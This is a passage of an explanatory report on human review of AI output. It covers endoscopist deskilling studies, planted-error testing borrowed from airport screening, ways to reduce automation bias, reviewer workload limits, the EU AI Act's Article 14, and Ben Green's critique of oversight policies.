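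Unmeasured differences between the two periods are harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The reason for the colonoscopy is unknown for more than a third of the patients in each period, so nobody can check whether the new patients were at lower risk. Sánchez adds that the rate might vary with the season.

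Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may have biased the results and attribute it mainly to the suspension. Because doctors were replacing screening colonoscopies with diagnostic ones, their total workload may have grown much less than this count did. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

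The drop was also uneven. Rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at two centres that started with high rates, and by about one and four points at the other two, based on the published totals. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell most at the best centres, but it explains less well the fall across all four together.

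In The Hospitalist, the researchers said that a decline in several centres and among most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". But the five women among the 19 doctors contributed about two-thirds of the overall fall in the detection rate. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The statistical model gives each doctor a different starting rate but assumes that AI affected them all equally, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

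Budzyń and colleagues defend the short study period by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. This argument counts against an unrelated drift in skill, but also against the idea that AI made the doctors forget how to find adenomas. It is more plausible that the doctors concentrated less on days without the software, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused. If so, their attention might recover within days, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

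### Results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts after doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma, so only the changes between phases are comparable with the Polish figures.

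| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, the last two columns cover the same months, because doctors alternated between days with and without AI.

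The six experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. However, the software had not helped these doctors while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be reluctant to use such software effectively, and a doctor who ignores the software's boxes is unlikely to come to depend on them.

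Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect could be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies and was well placed to compare their designs.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with that explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. As in Poland, its doctors worked both with and without AI, but their detection rate without it did not decline. Doctors who started with high rates kept improving. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

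Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill. The study was also not randomised, and matching did not make its two groups of patients fully alike. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this gap to unmeasured differences between the groups. They urge caution about their result.

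The evidence that experienced endoscopists permanently lose skill is therefore weak. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two co-authors now describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### From colonoscopy to desk work

Unaided skill matters both when the software is off and when it is on but misses something. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* reports that detection software gives smaller or less consistent benefits for serrated lesions, which are growths that look different from ordinary adenomas. The Polish study did not count most of these. Budzyń and his co-authors agree that the loss of skill could be greater for serrated lesions because they take more effort to find, but nobody in this exchange had tested that.

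Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, told Rogelberg that doctors may have got used to looking for the AI's box, much as drivers who rely on Google Maps stop finding their own way, but he had no data on the cause. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited by both Budzyń's and Pedersen's teams, found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI.

A court attorney who reads highlighted passages all day could develop the same habit. But a brief loss of concentration is more serious for an endoscopist, who can miss a growth that passes out of view in seconds.

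Desk workers may also lose far more practice than these doctors did. In the second Polish period, doctors still performed 47% of the study's colonoscopies without AI, while a reviewer who handles only exceptions might go months without judging an ordinary item from scratch. The cases that reach reviewers may also require a different skill. A lawyer deciding whether an ambiguous email is responsive has to interpret an email she already has, whereas detection rates measure whether doctors notice growths. These studies therefore cannot show whether people who stop doing the first pass become worse at judging difficult cases.

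### Learning the job with AI

The results for the seven less experienced Norwegian doctors are mildly reassuring. They had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and they found more polyps while the software was on. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but three of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. If each doctor had done the same share of colonoscopies as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%, close to the original 32%. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

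These doctors recorded their last colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first ones, so one might have expected practice alone to improve their results. The software could have cancelled out that improvement by slowing their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after the first 300 colonoscopies. The trial had no group of similar doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show whether the software slowed learning.

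*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compares endoscopists who trained with AI to those who trained conventionally, once both groups were working independently. It reports better quality measures for the group that trained with AI. The study covered only six endoscopists, so differences in ability or teaching could explain the result.

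Professionals are more worried. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may not develop the search patterns of the best endoscopists. In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. In the curriculum's vote, 93% agreed that clinicians need basic competence in standard procedures before using AI. The curriculum states that no study directly supports this, and it makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI.

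All the trainees in these studies performed colonoscopies themselves, so the results concern learning with AI's help. They offer little evidence about what happens when AI takes over the work that juniors learned from, as when a law firm has a model code every email and its junior lawyers lose that practice altogether.

How much that matters depends on what people learned from the old work. A junior who codes thousands of emails and hears from a senior about mistakes probably learns a good deal, while a contract reviewer who spends under two minutes on each document and never hears about mistakes may learn much less. A firm could test this by having some new lawyers code several thousand documents before they check any AI output, and having others start with checking. Both groups would later review the same unfamiliar documents without AI.

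### Scheduled work without AI

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more optimistic reading in another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (they reused the study's title). They argue that doctors who leave part of a task to AI may use the attention they save elsewhere, for example to examine the bowel wall more completely. But this becomes unsafe, they say, if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of performance with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees. Neither letter reports results from trying them.

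The Polish doctors regularly worked without AI because the trial switched the software off on random days. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent the fall. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix of work with and without AI, and showed no decline. Neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so neither can show whether the days without it helped. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to constant AI use and others to regular days without it, then test everyone without AI.

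Switching the software off may also do little unless doctors learn what they missed. The days without AI in Poland were part of a trial, and the study does not describe any extra coaching or feedback. A training session could add both, for instance by having a second doctor review a recording, but that would need its own test.

The European curriculum recommends monitoring detection rates before, during and after the introduction of AI. Results from 19 Polish doctors show that this is difficult to do for individual doctors. Each contributed an average of about 42 colonoscopies to the period before AI. At a detection rate of 28%, the margin of error for that many colonoscopies is roughly 14 percentage points either way. A clinic would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. A large clinic could pool its doctors' results, but it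 would still not know which doctors needed help.

If the software works, doctors who switch it off for practice could also miss growths in patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before it was introduced. Simulation avoids the risk to patients but may not reproduce the difficulty of steering a camera through a person. Desk work is easier to practise safely. A law firm can give its reviewers documents from a closed case, hide the AI's answers and compare the reviewers' decisions with those of a lawyer who knew the case.

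## Ways to make human review catch more errors

Testing reviewers on documents from a closed case shows how well they can perform when they know they are being tested. Airports, by contrast, test screeners during live work by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags, a technique known as threat image projection. This gives screeners something to find in a job where real weapons are very rare, and gives managers a record of what each screener misses.

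### Planted errors

The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Broadbent, who in 1964 described similar suggestions for radar monitoring and industrial inspection. The US airport security agency, TSA, says in *Threat Image Projection* that it uses the software every day to test its officers and shape their training.

At a typical airport, the software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener inspects the X-ray again without the added item. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level.

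In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They calculated how many planted items it takes to distinguish strong screeners from weak ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and is adequate for comparing groups. Experts recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as who needs retraining, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 items per screener. The number grew as average scores approached 90%, because screeners' scores then differed less.

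Buser and colleagues also compared these scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted items also did better in the covert tests. But they passed only 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than on planted items. The scores are therefore useful for ranking screeners but overestimate how much they would catch.

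Some planted items look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws seem to explain little of the inflated scores. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that items at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but that removing that clue would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The people who run covert tests may hide items better than software does.

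### Do planted errors improve detection?

These airport studies did not compare screening with and without planted items, so the evidence that planting helps people find real targets comes mainly from experiments. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, each followed by feedback, to 250 ordinary displays made students better at finding the ordinary Ts without increasing false alarms. In another experiment with two kinds of target, planting raised detection from 68% to 76%.

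When the researchers planted only one kind of target, students got no better at finding the other kind. A bank that plants only wrong figures in AI-written loan summaries may therefore not make its reviewers any better at noticing a missing condition. It would also have to delete some true statements from the summaries.

Planting was also much more frequent in the laboratory. A sixth of the displays in Becker's first experiment were planted, compared with 2.9% of the bags at Buser's airport. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works by making targets seem more common, but a screener who sees a weapon in 3% of bags still has good reason to think weapons are rare.

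In other experiments, Wolfe's group found only one remedy that worked for missed rare targets, which was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this also raised false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe two later studies, one of cervical cancer screeners and one of baggage screeners, in which such bursts also improved the ability to tell targets from non-targets.

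Chen and Howe tested whether planting tumours in extra images could replace a second reader in breast screening. Volunteers searched for simulated tumours, which appeared in 4% of images. In one arrangement, two people read each image. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images with planted tumours, which raised the share of images containing a tumour to 44%. Planting increased both hits and false alarms, with no clear gain in accuracy, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, and none of them were radiologists.

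Whether extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the first section's invented example, reviewers received 1,500 items containing 180 AI errors, missed 54 of the errors and wrongly reversed 26 correct items. If planting raised their catch rate from 70% to 80% but also raised wrong reversals from 2% to 5% of correct items, they would miss 36 errors and wrongly reverse 66 correct items. Total mistakes would rise from 80 to 102, with 18 fewer missed errors but 40 more wrong reversals, so planting would help only if a missed error did more than about twice as much harm as a wrong reversal.

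### What 18 out of 20 shows

Estimating one reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. Suppose a bank plants 20 errors in a reviewer's work and she catches 18. Her estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. If she caught 180 out of 200, the interval would narrow to 85–94%. But if 2% of items contained planted errors, she would have to review 10,000 items to see 200 of them.

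A larger sample does not help if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones. Suppose she catches 90% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. If all the planted errors are obvious but half of the AI's own errors are subtle, her catch rate on the AI's errors is 65%, the average of the two. Based on the planted errors, the bank would expect her to miss 18 of 180 real errors, but she would miss 63. Planting 200 errors instead of 20 would narrow the interval around 90%, leaving 65% far outside it, and so make the bank more confident in the wrong number.

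The best source of realistic test errors is the AI's past mistakes. A bank can collect mistakes that reviewers missed but someone else later found, change the names and amounts, and plant them in new work. This method still misses any kind of mistake that nobody has discovered.

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 34% of 230 US bank professionals chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, the most common answer. In the same article, consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies periodically insert errors into AI output, record whether reviewers catch them and share the results anonymously with the team. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. The article reports no results from a bank that has tried either method.

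Planted errors are riskier in office work than in airport screening, where the false gun exists only on the screen. A false income figure in a loan summary could affect a real decision if the reviewer misses it, so the software would have to restore the correct figure before anyone acted on the file. Reviewers may also resent hidden tests, especially if a low score affects their pay. They are more likely to accept a test that managers announce in advance and use mainly to improve training.

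### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Planted errors encourage reviewers to look harder, and hiding the AI's answer makes them form their own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested hiding the answer in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people and a simulated AI that predates current language models. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose ingredient swaps to reduce carbohydrates. The AI gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong.

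Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice to appear, or click to see it. Taking these three obstacles together, participants who faced them accepted wrong advice less often than those who were just shown an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The obstacles also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding mental work than to those who don't, so they may be least effective for the reviewers who need help.

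Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer can also make reviewers more likely to reject correct answers. In a later trial, reported in *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This trade-off is worthwhile if the AI is often wrong, but probably not if it is right 97% of the time.

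The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer did not take longer, perhaps because they had to examine the X-ray either way. Judging first adds more time where AI would otherwise save people a search. In the Los Angeles court trial, students took about 49 seconds per requirement without the tool and 37 with it. A student who judged first would need the full 49 seconds plus time to compare answers, so the tool would no longer save time.

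An organisation can limit the extra time by choosing a random tenth of items and hiding the AI's answer on those until the reviewer has judged them. If this adds 20 seconds to each chosen item, the average review time across all items rises by only two seconds. The first judgments also show how well each reviewer does without AI. The safety net in the German breast screening study limited the extra time by prompting radiologists to reconsider only a small share of scans.

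Before reading an AI-drafted brief, a lawyer can spend ten minutes listing the court decisions and arguments she expects it to contain. She can then check whether the draft may have wrongly left out anything on her list. Forming a complete judgment of her own beforehand would require writing the brief herself.

### Re-reviewing what the AI settled alone

Planted errors and blind first judgments don't help with items that never reach a person. To find mistakes in those items, someone has to draw a random sample of what the AI settled and judge each one from scratch. Aviation security has a similar safeguard. Buser and colleagues mention that national rules can require staff to hand-search a set percentage of bags, which can reveal things nobody noticed on the X-ray.

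A sample is most useful for finding errors that share a cause. In the first section's example, the AI settled 8,500 items alone and got 120 of them wrong. Suppose the organisation re-reviews 500 of those items, and its reviewers catch 70% of the errors in them.

| Errors with the same cause | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance that a reviewer catches at least one |
|---|---|---|
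| 60 | 97% | 92% |
| 20 | 70% | 57% |
| 5 | 26% | 19% |
| 1 | 6% | 4% |

If 60 of the errors come from one badly worded instruction, the reviewers will almost certainly find at least one of them, and rewording the instruction could correct all 60. They probably won't find an isolated error. At two minutes per item, reviewing the sample takes about 17 hours, compared with 50 hours for the 1,500 items that the system routes to people.

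At a wrong-reversal rate of 2%, the sample's reviewers would catch about five errors but also object to about ten correct items. A second person should therefore check all 15 objections before anyone rewrites the instructions. The check takes half an hour at the same pace.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a related combination for SNAP, the US food benefit programme. In one version, people review only the cases that AI flags. In the other, they also give some unflagged cases an ordinary review. When the AI flags 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reach the target when people review only flagged cases, and 25 reach it with the combination.

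When the simulation assumes that people are worse at correcting the errors that AI flags, the combination brings 24 jurisdictions to the target, slightly fewer than when the AI flags fewer errors. This is because flagged cases get no later ordinary review, so an error that survives the first check goes uncorrected. An organisation should therefore sample the items that people have approved as well as those that the AI settled. These results come from a model with assumed rates, and no agency has yet confirmed them in practice.

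### Limits on volume and time

Attention declines during monotonous searching. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes earlier studies in which performance on very demanding tasks dropped within five to ten minutes. One study of airport screeners found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), cabin baggage screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then stop for at least ten.

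That takes up to a third of a screener's time away from the images, but screeners can do other work during that time. At the airport in Buser's study, they rotated through four checkpoint positions, usually about every 20 minutes. Office reviewers could also alternate between checking AI output and other work. A 20-minute interval may not suit them, because reading a contract is slower and more varied than watching a stream of bags.

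A limit on the number of items is harder to design. A Mondaq commentary on AI governance contrasts reviewers who have the time and support to disagree with the AI and those who are free to reject an output but have to clear several hundred items by the end of the day. Only reviewers with time and support are likely to reject outputs when they should. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people whose pay rewards speed will probably defer to the AI.

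However, a limit on reviewers' load can let through more errors than it prevents if it leaves more items unread. Suppose reviewers have a fixed 50 hours for the 1,500 routed items, which contain 180 errors. At two minutes per item, they catch 126. A manager then halves the load to 750 items at four minutes each, and the catch rate rises from 70% to 85%. If the manager picks the 750 at random, they contain about 90 errors and reviewers catch only 76. To match the original 126, the 750 items would have to contain about 148 of the 180 errors, which requires a much better routing rule. Alternatively, the manager could pay for 100 hours, enough to review all 1,500 items at four minutes each and catch 153 errors.

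The assumed rise to 85% is also optimistic for some tasks, because forcing people to respond more slowly did not reduce misses in the laboratory. Before paying for the extra time, a manager should plant errors and measure the catch rate at both speeds.

Some organisations may find that careful review costs more than the AI saves. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business gives the example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who spends 11 hours verifying them. He says companies have a commercial incentive not to report the verification time.

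### Explanations that persuade

There is only weak evidence that reviewers catch more errors when an AI gives reasons for its answers, though many tools do so on the theory that reviewers will reject poorly reasoned answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help improved decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

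In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this baseline by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw images showing what the model had relied on, accuracy fell 9.1 points from the baseline, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The images showed the bias, but most clinicians evidently did not use them to detect it.

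Explanations can help reviewers catch errors when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the suggested route much quicker than solving the maze. The cited quotes in the Los Angeles court tool make checking easier in the same way. An explanation that an email is responsive because it "concerns pricing strategy" gives the reviewer only the document review tool's conclusion, so the reviewer still has to read the email.

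Reviewers still need to see some reasons for the AI's output. Mondaq points out that they may be unable to evaluate it if they see only the result and an unexplained confidence score. An explanation is useful if reviewers who see it reject more of the AI's wrong answers without also rejecting more of the right ones, and an organisation can test this with planted errors.

### What Article 14 requires

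Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require some organisations to address these problems. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including AI that evaluates students' work, filters job applications or helps a court interpret facts and law. The high-risk list does not include document review by a private law firm.

Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on its output, particularly when it gives recommendations for human decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions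 for policing and border control. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, for the uses on the list. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported the changes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

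Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. A supplier might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual, but reviewers who know about a bias may still not resist it. Because the article requires oversight to be effective, regulators have a basis for demanding more, but they will have to decide what counts as evidence of effectiveness.

### Green's objection

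In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that they depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that most people lack. Research shows that people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, so a human check does not reliably correct a faulty algorithm.

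Green also argues that the human check makes the algorithm easier to adopt. Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that wrongly rejects many applicants. The public would probably object if the software decided alone. If the agency promises that an official will review every rejection, that objection becomes much weaker, even if the official overturns almost none of them. When a wrongly rejected applicant complains, the agency and the software company can also blame the official, who had no say in the software's design. Green proposes that agencies show that the algorithm is appropriate, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the system.

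Human oversight can work when organisations test it and fund it. Students in the Los Angeles trial, who had a checklist, cited evidence and several minutes for each case, corrected most of the AI tool's mistakes. Swedish radiologists who read scans with AI found more cancers without more false positives. Neither result would have been likely if the reviewers had seen only a recommendation and an "approve" button.

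This reply addresses the claim that people cannot oversee AI, but not the claim about legitimacy. Researchers measured errors in the Los Angeles and Swedish studies, but an agency can offer the same reassurance by promising human review without measuring anything. Green's own proposal allows oversight that is supported by evidence, so the remaining dispute is largely about who has to produce that evidence and when.

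Mondaq's commentary distinguishes between a control stated in a policy, the mechanism that carries it out and the record showing that it operated. The benefits agency's policy is that an official reviews each rejection. The mechanism includes the official's time, access to the applicant's file and authority to overturn the decision. A log of approvals would be a poor record, because an official who read nothing would produce the same log as one who read everything and agreed. Planting realistic errors and re-reviewing rejections that officials upheld would distinguish the two. If officials caught only 40% of the planted errors, the agency could no longer cite their review as a reason to trust the software.
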